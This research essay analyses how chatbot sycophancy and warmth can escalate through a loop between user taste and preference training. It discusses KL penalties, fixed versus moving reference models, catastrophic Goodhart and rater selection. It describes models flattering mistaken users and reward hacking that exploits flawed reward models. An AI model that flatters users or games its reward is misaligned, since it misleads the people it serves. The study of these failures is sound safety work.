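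In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people in the United States for three weeks. They randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI at all. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal problems and rated each one. The sycophantic version made people feel more understood throughout, and this feeling grew over the three weeks, more steeply than it did in the neutral group. Ratings of mood and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly.

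The AI kept no memory of earlier conversations, so it could not have learned to understand anyone better. The change must have come from the users, which makes it the best evidence in the study that exposure matters. But users can feel more understood by a chatbot without giving flattery more weight when they choose between responses.

Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic version also narrowed the gap between how inclined people were to seek advice from friends and family and how inclined they were to seek it from the AI, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The difference appeared early and persisted, so it could reflect a liking participants already had.

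Ibrahim and colleagues ran a choice test with 500 people outside the three-week study. Each talked briefly with all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Running the same test at the end of the three-week study would have shown whether exposure raised that percentage.

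The other experiment found that enjoyment and desire can move in opposite directions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied warmth in the form of humor, simulated emotion and personal interest in the user. They altered a model's internal activations to create five versions, from cold to very warm. Over a slightly wider range of settings, the same adjustment raised the model's score on sycophancy tests from 37 to 89 percent. About 2,000 adults in the UK each talked to one of the five versions every weekday for four weeks.

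In the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the 20th, the difference was only 4 points, because they had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. On this measure c is negative, so exposure would damp the loop, as it does in the cricket populations where Ψ is below zero.

Yet after four weeks, the people with warm versions reported a stronger wish for future AI companionship, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate sample of 1,506 people, a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. Participants in the four-week study also felt sadder each week when the conversations ended. Their sadness grew faster with warm versions, although most of the growth came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. These measures suggest that c is positive.

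Exposure may therefore damp or drive the loop depending on what developers measure. Long-term users' ratings could fall as they enjoy the model less, while return rates could keep rising because people want companionship. In OpenAI's April A/B tests, the sycophantic version did well on both ratings and return rates.

Averages also hide large differences between people. In Kirk and colleagues' study, 45 percent of participants came to both like and want the AI more, and 23 percent came to want it more but like it less. If people who grow to like a chatbot use it for longer and leave more feedback, the ratings could shift even if the average user's taste stays the same.

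However, engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship were all highest with a moderately warm version rather than the warmest. This resembles Lande's absolute preference, in which females have a fixed ideal, more than the open-ended preference that makes runaway easier. For a runaway, the ideal would have to rise with exposure. Typical models released in 2025 were still somewhat less warm than the ideal, so ratings could favor more warmth for a while even if people's taste never changed.

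### Calls to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back on delusional beliefs. Some users told the company that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. After protests, OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's style.

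OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it (Small, 2026, in *Entrepreneur*). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described users who tried to recreate it.

The protests show that some people had become strongly attached to GPT-4o, but they aren't evidence that using it had changed their taste, because people who already wanted a warm and agreeable chatbot were the most likely to stay with it. OpenAI reported that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day in early 2026. That figure understates its appeal, since it was no longer the default and OpenAI had brought it back only for subscribers.

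A small group can still influence the next model if the company responds to it. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT could become friendlier again because OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems. Customers also gained a choice of personalities. That month, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

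## Penalties for moving away from a reference model

In animals, a strong enough pull toward a fixed optimum can stop a runaway ornament. A penalty for moving away from a reference model may do the same in preference training, but only if developers keep the same reference from round to round.

### The objective and its solution

For each prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

average reward − (1/β)·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

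where π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two models give every response with the same probability, and it increases as π favors responses that the reference model would rarely give. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the algorithm often estimates the penalty token by token and adds the reward at the end of the response. Many papers write β for the weight on the penalty itself, so a larger β there means weaker training. Here it means stronger training.

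The best possible policy takes the familiar form

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(β·r(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues show that the objective can be rewritten as

(1/β)·log Z − (1/β)·KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, so the objective is highest when the remaining KL divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

This formula reweights responses that the reference model can already give. With β = 1, if one response scores 2.3 points higher than another, the formula raises its probability relative to the other's about tenfold. Real training only approximates this result.

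### A fixed reference and a moving one

Suppose some trait x has a normal distribution across the reference model's responses, with mean 0 and variance σ², and the reward is w·x. Multiplying that bell curve by exp(βwx) produces another bell curve with the same variance and a new mean:

m = βσ²w

The KL divergence between the two curves is m²/(2σ²). If σ = 1 and βw = 0.5, the average response moves by half a standard deviation, and the KL divergence is 0.125 nats.

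If the next round uses the same reference, the new mean is again βσ²w, with whatever value w has by then. The previous model influences the new one only through people's taste. This is the two-line model with k = 1 and g = βσ², so the equilibrium is

m* = βσ²w0 / (1 − cβσ²)

and it is stable only if cβσ² is below 1. For example, let σ = 1, w0 = 1 and c = 1.5. With β = 0.7 the loop gain is 1.05 and the trait runs away. With β = 0.5 the gain is 0.75 and the trait settles at 2. With β = 0.2 it settles at about 0.29. A strong enough penalty therefore restores a stable equilibrium, and strengthening it further moves that equilibrium closer to the reference.

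Now suppose each round takes the last model as its reference. The bell curve that training multiplies is already centered on the last model's mean, so the shifts add up:

m(next) = m + βσ²w

This is the two-line model with k = 0. The table compares the two cases for σ = 1 and a constant taste, with βw = 0.5.

| Round | Trait, fixed reference | KL from the start, fixed reference | Trait, moving reference | KL from the start, moving reference |
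|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 2.5 | 3.125 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 5.0 | 12.5 |

With a moving reference, each model diverges from the previous one by 0.125 nats, so a developer who checked only that divergence would see the same small step ten times. But the divergence from the original model grows with the square of the number of rounds. After ten rounds it is 12.5 nats, and the average response has more of the trait than all but about one in 3.5 million of the original model's responses.

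If taste stays constant, ten rounds with a moving reference have the same ideal result as a single round with a penalty ten times weaker. This also holds for a yes-or-no trait: with the 60–40 raters, ten such rounds at β = 1 raise agreement to 98 percent, as does a single round at β = 10.

A penalty with a moving reference therefore only slows the escalation. If w0 = 1, c = 1 and a = 0.5, the trait eventually doubles about every 2.6 rounds when βσ² is 0.5. Making the penalty ten times stronger increases the doubling time to about 15 rounds. With a fixed reference, the trait would have been stable at both penalty strengths.

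With a moving reference, any positive c, however small, eventually produces a runaway. If c is negative because people tire of the trait, the loop can settle even without the penalty. The trait then rises until people stop rewarding it, unless training is so strong that it repeatedly overshoots.

If developers stop rewarding the trait altogether, it returns to its original level in the next round under a fixed reference but stays where it is under a moving one, because the penalty is now measured from the level the trait has reached. With a moving reference, the trait can therefore settle at any level, much as a population can stop anywhere on Lande's line of equilibria, and developers would have to penalize it to bring it down.

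A fixed reference model may itself be flawed. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored after the April update may already have been too sycophantic, and a penalty for moving away from it would have kept later models close to its level of flattery.

Developers can also limit the KL divergence instead of penalizing it. Aouad and colleagues describe such a limit as the consensus recipe against overoptimization. For the bell-curve trait, a limit of K nats from a fixed reference keeps the mean within σ√(2K) of the reference mean, however people's taste changes. Even a loop with a gain above 1 would stop escalating, but only once it reached the limit.

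However, a limit loose enough to be suitable for preventing overoptimization may be too loose to contain a single trait. Under Aouad and colleagues' rule, a million comparisons would justify a limit of up to about 14 nats. If training used all of that on one trait, the trait could move by more than 5 standard deviations. The recommended limit would also rise as developers collected more comparisons, even if the new ones only reflected a change in taste.

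### Why weak training still favors agreement

A strong penalty makes each shift small, but does not generally reverse it. The covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues gives the exact change for any β. If g measures some behavior in a response, such as whether it agrees with the user, then training changes the average of g by

Cov(g, exp(β·r)) / Z

where the covariance is taken across the reference model's responses. When β is small, exp(β·r) is close to 1 + β·r, which gives the simpler rule behind the two-line model. A reward that favors agreement on average therefore makes agreement rise as soon as β is above zero.

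With the 60–40 raters, for example, training at β = 0.1 raises agreement only from 50 to 51 percent, which is easy to miss in a test. After a hundred such rounds, agreement would reach 98 percent with a moving reference but would stay at 51 percent with a fixed reference and constant rater taste.

The direction of the effect can change when β is large, because exp(β·r) gives increasing weight to the highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct a case of this. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of the reference model's responses agree with a mistaken user and score 1. The other half correct the user, and one in ten of these corrections is outstanding and scores 5, while the rest score 0. Agreement has the higher average reward, so weak training increases it. Above a β of about 0.3, however, agreement falls below its original 50 percent, and at β = 1 it is down to 15 percent.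 In this case a stronger penalty would make the model more sycophantic. The opposite can happen if the rare high scores go to agreeing responses.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether rewards favor agreement in practice. They took factual questions and added pressure toward a wrong answer. In some prompts the user suggested an answer but admitted being unsure, and in others the user asked whether the model was sure of its first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

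On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, responses that agreed with the user received a higher average reward than corrections. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's answer. It was similar for all three reward models, so using a larger one did not remove the problem, at least within this range of sizes. On the remaining prompts, corrections received the higher average reward, so optimization should make the model less sycophantic.

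These figures may partly reflect style, because the instructions to support the user could have made responses warmer or more confident, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or emotional tone. They also note that companies often use much larger private reward models. The tilt probably comes from raters' own biases, but the experiment measured only the reward models trained on their judgments.

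To test whether the tilt predicts behavior, Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts according to which kind of response the reward favored. They then applied best-of-N sampling, which has its own covariance formula:

change in g = N·Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the original model's responses that score no higher than the given one. Raising N gives more weight to responses that score near the top, much as raising β does.

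As N grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward favored agreement and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. The responses came from a different model than the one used to measure the tilt, so the prediction carried over between models. But the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the responses, which makes a match likely. Separately, a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version it started from. This comparison is closer to real training but involved only one pair of models.

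### Early measurements of the penalty

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization in 2022 and found that the KL penalty played only a modest role. They varied the penalty's weight, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score, which stood in for human judgment, depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against distance, so its effect resembled stopping training early.

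The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore turned it off in their other reinforcement learning experiments. They warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

In a single round of training, stopping early and penalizing distance may have similar effects. The choice matters more over several rounds, because stopping early limits only how far the model moves in each round, and those moves can add up. A penalty tied to the original model discourages movement based on the total distance from that model.

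Gao and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also discourages large steps away from a recent version of the policy, so the reference moves within a single run. Discouraging large steps made the divergence from the starting model grow much more slowly and seemed to produce less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Without the explicit penalty, the divergence still grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as in the moving-reference column of the table.

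They used this pattern to estimate what happens when developers repeat RLHF with fresh feedback. For reinforcement learning, their curve was

gold score = d·(u − v·log d)

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence from the start, and u and v are constants. If n rounds each cover a distance of d/n, and each has a new reward model that is as accurate as the first, the final score becomes

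gold score = d·(u − v·log d + v·log n)

Splitting the same total movement into ten rounds therefore adds about 2.3·v·d to the score, which is a good reason to let a model move in stages, with new ratings at each stage. But if people's taste follows the model, the stages become the moving-reference loop.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of human ones. Smaller models and models with tighter KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length. A tight budget can therefore keep a model close to its reference overall while doing little to limit the particular trait developers are worried about.

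Gao and colleagues make the related point that some changes to a policy increase the KL divergence without affecting the reward, while small, well-targeted changes can alter its behavior substantially. Suppose one prompt in a hundred contains a false belief, and training raises agreement on those prompts from 50 to 98 percent. If nothing else changes, the divergence is about 0.6 nats on those prompts but only 0.006 averaged over all prompts, so the change would barely count toward a limit on the average.

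### When reward errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a KL penalty can protect a model from errors in its reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They treated the proxy reward as the sum of a response's true value and an error, and found that whether the penalty protects the model depends on how common extreme errors are.

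A distribution has a heavy tail if, as x grows, the probability of values above x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Financial returns are a familiar example. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, policies exist with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

Such a policy behaves like the reference model almost all the time, and very occasionally gives a response with an enormous reward. For example, suppose the probability of a reward above x is 1/x³ for x of at least 1. A policy could give responses with rewards above 10,000 one time in a thousand. This would raise the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only 0.02 nats. If the policy instead gave rewards above a million once in 100,000 responses, the same gain would require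 a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the reward had a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average by 15 would require at least 112.5 nats.

If the extreme rewards come from errors, the responses that earn them may be no better than average. The policy then has a very high reward, almost no penalty and no more true value than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. A stronger penalty does not rule it out, because the policy can still earn a very high reward while keeping the penalty arbitrarily small.

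The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Other policies can earn very high rewards while moving far from the reference, and the training process determines which kind emerges. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a bounded or light-tailed reward would prevent the problem. However, limiting the reward can create a new error when extreme outcomes matter, as they do for an AI that trades stocks.

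With light tails, the penalty constrains average reward, because a small KL divergence permits only a small change in it. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true value and error are independent and both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit, then gradually weakening the penalty raises true value without limit.

An error can average zero at every level of true value and still fail the independence condition. In one of the paper's examples, errors occur only in responses of middling quality, where they are large but average zero. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive errors, so selecting for high scores does not find excellent responses.

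Runaway would probably violate this condition. Suppose people originally liked moderate warmth, and months of use lead them to reward much more of it. Judged by their original taste, the new reward's error is largest for the warmest responses, which are also among those they would have liked least. The penalty can still limit how far the model moves toward those responses, but weakening it would not make the model's responses better by the original standard.

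To see which case applies to real systems, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

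Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's own texts. It was so improbable under the Llama model that using it just 1 percent of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence from that model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. If the rewards were heavy-tailed, a small divergence could instead produce a large gain in reward.

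The tests suggest that catastrophic Goodhart was not a problem for these two reward models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences and a light-tailed reward does not guarantee light-tailed error. Something else may therefore explain why the gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that error and true value were not independent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

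### Which reference developers use now

Fixed references still appear to be standard in RLHF. Lambert says the reference is usually a static copy of the instruction-tuned model but can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, describes the same approach. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) says that a penalty is commonly added to stabilize training, keep the text fluent and reduce reward hacking (earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward).

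Researchers disagree more about whether to use the penalty when training models to reason. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) cites four papers that argue for dropping it, on the grounds that models naturally move away from their starting point as they learn to reason step by step. It responds that this argument mostly applies to base models, which have not yet had supervised fine-tuning, and that a penalty still helps when training starts from a more developed model.

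*Scaling Up RL* periodically replaces the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy rather than keeping it fixed. As training went on, the penalty had come to dominate the objective and the updates had shrunk. Replacing the reference allowed the model to keep improving. In the two-line model, the updates shrink because the penalty acts as a restoring force, which pulls the policy back harder the further it has moved, until a reset removes the accumulated pull.

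*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that resetting the reference helps in preference training too. Resets worked better than a weaker penalty from the beginning, and better than a schedule that kept the original reference but divided the penalty's weight by i in round i. In theory, resets and this schedule lead to the same policy if every round reaches its optimum. The paper attributes the difference to the path taken during training, because a recent reference keeps the policy near responses that the reward model judged well in the previous round, while a weaker penalty does not.

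Moving the reference can help a model learn more from a flawed reward when people's preferences are fixed, but if their preferences follow the model, it removes the restoring force that could have stopped a runaway. An experiment on reward hacking cannot detect this problem if its standard of quality stays fixed.

*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) proposes keeping the original reference model but weighting the penalty by how certain that model was about each token. In its experiments on addition problems, this worked better than the standard penalty. In preference training, it would weaken the penalty where the original model was uncertain. For a yes-or-no trait such as agreement, those are also the cases where optimization can change the model's behavior the most.

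Textbooks and research papers are only indirect evidence of what large developers do with their commercial models. Even a developer who keeps the reference fixed during each training run may change it between releases, because a new release often starts from its own instruction-tuned model. If that model's training examples include responses from the previous release, the new reference inherits some of the old release's traits.

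Suppose it inherits a share s of the previous shift. The first line of the two-line model then becomes

m(next) = s·m + βσ²w

so k equals 1 − s, and the loop is stable only if cβσ² is below 1 − s. If the new reference inherits 80 percent of the shift, the threshold falls from 1 to 0.2. A loop with cβσ² = 0.5 would then run away, even though every training run had a fixed reference and the same penalty. How much of the shift carries over depends on the data used to build each new reference, and on how much of that data comes from outside the loop.

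## Fresh and diverse raters

Developers can also try to break the loop by changing where the ratings come from. They can collect new ratings from the same people, recruit a wider range of people, or recruit people whom the model has not yet influenced. These remedies have different effects, but advice to use "fresh" or "diverse" raters often doesn't distinguish between them.

In the two-line model, raters' taste settles at w0 + c·m. New ratings from the same people measure this sum more accurately without changing it. Recruiting a wider range of people changes the average w0, but it changes c only if the newcomers respond differently to exposure. Only people who have not used the AI model give ratings without the c·m term, so recruiting them is the one remedy that directly lowers c.

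### New ratings from the same people

New ratings help when the reward model is wrong about what people like. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this in a simulation where a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human judge. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on the judge's choices had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the judge chose between them. A new reward model learned from these choices, and the policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps.

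The researchers varied what each round took over from earlier ones.

| Carried between rounds | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only; a sample from all rounds, with the total held constant; all rounds together | All rounds together worked best, especially at 50 to 200 nats from the original model |
| Reward model | Latest only; the mean or the lowest score across all rounds' models; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models; using the mean or the lowest score improved most with larger ones |
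| Starting policy | The original model; the previous round's policy; a blend of the previous round's starting and final policies | The original model was the most reliable start |

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the original model. By the fourth round, runs that restarted from the original model kept a positive score even far from it. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

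Pooling all rounds gave the last reward model four times as much data, which probably explains part of its advantage. But a reward model trained only on the latest comparisons also did much better than one trained on the first round's, so ratings of the current policy's responses help even when the amount of data stays the same.

Runs that continued from the previous policy often failed to recover. They overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Runs that sampled comparisons in the same way but restarted from the original model improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failures to a loss of entropy, meaning that long training had narrowed the range of responses and left the algorithm little to choose between. Accurate ratings are of limited use when a model rarely produces good responses. Blending the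 policies helped on average but did not fix the worst runs.

The judge never changed, so the experiment tested error correction and not taste drift. If taste did drift, pooling would also retain early ratings from people with less exposure. The reward would then follow the average of all past tastes, and each new round would count for less. In the two-line model with a loop gain of 1.5, the trait doubles about every 11 rounds when only the latest ratings count. With pooling, it would eventually grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Pooling therefore slows the escalation a great deal, but the trait would still not level off.

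Gauthier and colleagues propose changing the policy's training instead of the ratings. Their method, foresighted policy optimization, adds a correction for the influence of the policy's responses on the next reward model. In a simplified form, the correction for a response y is

−γ·(r(y) − U(y))·‖∇r(y)‖²

Here r(y) is the response's reward, U(y) is its true value, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The last factor measures how easily training can change the reward model's score for that response. The correction therefore lowers the reward of overrated responses, especially those whose scores are easy to change.

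Developers do not know U, so a second version uses how much the response's score changed when the reward model was last updated. A drop suggests that the earlier reward model overrated the response.

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a policy with 1 billion parameters, using a frozen language model as the judge. After 500 rounds, another model compared the policies' answers to 817 questions about common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the version that used the judge's own preferences, which developers would not have, beat ordinary iterated RLHF 63 percent of the time. The version that did not use them won 55 percent of the time, with 374 ties.

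Changing tastes could make the second version harmful. If users grow fonder of warmth, each new reward model scores warm responses higher than the last. The correction adds a bonus to any response whose score is rising, so it would make warmth increase faster.

### Averaging over more people

A larger pool of raters cancels errors that differ from person to person. Suppose N people judge the same response, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The variance left in their average is

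ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Adding people shrinks only the second term. The table shows the variance left when σ = 1.

| Raters, N | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

At ρ = 0.3, a thousand raters are less accurate than four independent ones. Recruiting people whose errors are less correlated lowers ρ, which at this point helps far more than adding people of the same kind.

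*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes HUMAINE, an evaluation framework that recruits raters by demographic group and weights their answers to match census data. It cites evidence that demographic groups prefer different behavior from language models, so an average can conceal disagreement. It also cites evidence that human feedback underweights factual errors and favors responses that sound assertive. If most groups share these biases, a pool that matches the census will have them too.

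Averaging cannot remove a change in taste that all the raters share. The loop gain depends on the average c in the pool. For example, if half the raters had a c of 3 and the other half a c of −1, the average would be 1. With k = 0.2 and g = 0.1, the loop gain would be 0.5, instead of the 1.5 it would be if every rater had a c of 3, and the loop would be stable.

Such a mixture is possible, since experience shifted preferences in opposite directions in different cricket populations. But developers would have to recruit people based on how exposure affects them, and age, gender and nationality may not predict that.

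### Varied people need varied responses

Raters can express a taste only if the responses they compare differ in the relevant way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) showed how often the responses don't. The researchers surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Participants chose between responses to everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans. For most requests, the researchers had selected responses that differed on one of two scales from research on global values. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression.

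People within every country made widely different choices. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all of their scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that included only 41 percent of the participants' scores. A set of four responses from the same model included at least one with traditional values only 15 percent of the time, and at least one that emphasized security 30 percent of the time. These figures are approximate because a GPT-4o judge classified the responses, and it agreed with the researchers' labels in 80 to 91 percent of cases.

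Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could learn these preferences from PRISM, an existing dataset with varied raters and responses from 21 models. Four common training methods did poorly because the responses were too alike. When the researchers instead asked one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60 percent, and the share with a security-minded one rose to 53 percent. Training on these sets worked much better than training on responses drawn independently from all 21 models. The researchers used this approach to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in the five countries.

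The study measured broad values, not flattery or warmth, but the same problem would arise in runaway escalation. If a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time, two independent responses differ on this point in half of all pairs. If it agrees 98 percent of the time, they differ in only about 4 percent, so even raters who dislike flattery would have few chances to vote against it. Asking the model for contrasting responses restores those chances, but how raters vote still depends on their taste.

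Disagreement among raters also raises the question of where repeated training will settle. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) studies a loop in which a model generates K responses, someone picks one, and the next model learns from the picks. The probability of picking a response is proportional to exp(reward + noise), where the noise represents differences between raters and each rater's inconsistency.

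If the next model learns only from the picks, the loop converges on the responses with the highest average value of exp(reward + noise), provided the original model sometimes produces them. But if other responses score almost as well, a small change in the rewards can make the loop converge on an entirely different set.

All of the stability results require each round's training data to include some reference data, meaning examples from a fixed source outside the loop. When people choose among a finite number of responses, K, the proof requires a reference share above (K − 1)/K, which is more than half for two responses and more than three-quarters for four. With two responses and a reference share of three-quarters, changing any of the rewards by up to 0.1 changes the probability of any group of responses by at most 2.5 percentage points, however many rounds follow. When the number of responses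 to choose from is unlimited, a much smaller share can be enough. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether smaller shares would also work for finite K.

In this analysis, reference data is still necessary even with diverse raters. That conclusion partly depends on how the model represents diversity. It uses noise that is independent for each response, as if a different person had scored each one, so no rater has a consistent taste.

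For example, suppose everyone values a plain response at 1, while half the raters value a flattering response at 2 and the other half at −1. With unlimited responses to choose from, flattery takes over under the formula, because the average of exp(2) and exp(−1) is 3.9, while exp(1) is 2.7. But if each rater applied the same taste to every response, the loop would settle at about 29 percent flattery. When flattery is rare, the raters who like it pick it more often than the model produces it, and when it is common, the other raters do the same for plain responses.

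Lasting differences in taste could therefore restore a stable equilibrium in a loop that learns directly from each person's picks. Standard RLHF loses this protection because it fits a single reward to everyone's choices. Exposure could also remove it by making people's tastes more alike. Zhao and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that rewards stay fixed.

### Rating answers to one's own questions

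The person who writes a prompt is often the one who rates the response, as with the thumbs-up button in ChatGPT. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this makes rewards more sycophantic. They first define a measure of how much raters favor agreement.

Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and pair responses that agree with it with responses that correct it. If P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing response in such a mixed pair, the bias statistic is

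B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

over mixed pairs, weighted by how often the original model produces the responses. The statistic leaves out pairs in which both responses agree or both correct the user, because they do not affect how the reward compares agreement with correction.

If the Bradley–Terry model fits raters' choices, agreement gets a higher average reward than correction exactly when B is positive. For the 60–40 raters, B is 0.41. Strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, perhaps because agreeing would be dangerous. B is then about −0.09, so correction gets the higher average reward even though raters favor agreement in most of the pairs.

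Shapira and colleagues prove that a large enough B guarantees a higher average reward for agreement even when the Bradley–Terry model fits imperfectly. For example, if the fitted probabilities are wrong by 2 percentage points on average, and all the true and fitted probabilities lie between 10 and 90 percent, a B above 0.22 is enough.

A politically balanced pool of raters would not necessarily reduce B to zero, because B measures support for whatever the user believes. It can therefore be positive for prompts from both sides of the same debate.

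Shapira and colleagues consider two explanations for a positive B. Raters may prefer responses that support the user, even when they do not share the user's belief. Or they may prefer responses that match their own beliefs. In that case, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, since someone who writes a mistaken prompt usually holds the mistaken belief.

To see how large this second effect could be, suppose people who hold a false belief choose the agreeing response 80 percent of the time, and everyone else chooses it 35 percent of the time. If only the authors rate the responses, B is 1.39. If strangers rate them and one in five shares the belief, they choose the agreeing response 44 percent of the time and B falls to −0.24, which reverses the direction of training.

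Shapira and colleagues did not test this idea, so it remains a conjecture. A direct test would compare how authors and strangers rate the same pairs of responses. The result would also show whether the thumbs data could have made the GPT-4o update more sycophantic in this way.

Even if the conjecture is correct, sending prompts to strangers would mainly reduce how much people reward agreement to begin with, which would shift the equilibrium toward less agreement. It would not lower c if the strangers use the same model at home.

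### Raters the model has not influenced

Ratings from people with no exposure to the model lower the loop gain in the same way as a reward signal that ignores users' current taste. With the numbers from the GPT-4o example (k = 0.2, g = 0.1 and c = 3), the loop becomes stable when these people supply more than a third of the ratings, and a larger share moves the equilibrium closer to the original model. If w0 = 1, the trait settles at 2 when they supply half the ratings and at 0.5 when they supply all of them.

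Developers would have to keep replacing these raters, because comparing a model's responses exposes them to its traits. Suppose new raters arrive unexposed, and after each round their taste moves half the remaining distance toward its exposed level. With staggered replacements, the loop gain is 0.92 if each rater serves for five rounds and 1.01 if each serves for six, which is enough for the trait to run away. A stable contractor workforce may be more consistent and easier to train, but on these assumptions it would lose its independence within a few rounds.

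People with no exposure are also becoming hard to find. Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots, and others read text that chatbots have written. People who have used only a competitor's chatbot may not be a good substitute, because Zhang and colleagues found that different companies' models tend to express similar values. Representative sampling doesn't solve this problem, since it includes chatbot users in proportion to their numbers. The samples in Zhang and colleagues' study matched each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender, education and region, but not on chatbot use.

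Developers could ask raters how much they use chatbots and give more weight to ratings from those who have used them little, much as HUMAINE weights its raters to match the census. This weighting makes the average rating less precise. If 50 people in a pool of 1,000 have never used a chatbot and together receive half the weight, the average is about as precise as an average from 190 equally weighted people.

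Using raters who avoid chatbots could also introduce a different bias, because they probably differ from users in other ways. They may have disliked the models' style from the start, so their ratings would reflect a lower w0 as well as a lack of exposure. Some may also be worse at judging responses. Regular users may have learned to value short answers or admissions of uncertainty, and that change in taste may be an improvement.

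Randomly keeping some users on an older version for several months would avoid much of this selection problem. These users would still have had some exposure to the trait, but they would have missed its latest increase and would otherwise resemble everyone else. Comparing the two groups' ratings would also give an estimate of c.

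## Ratings given after reflection

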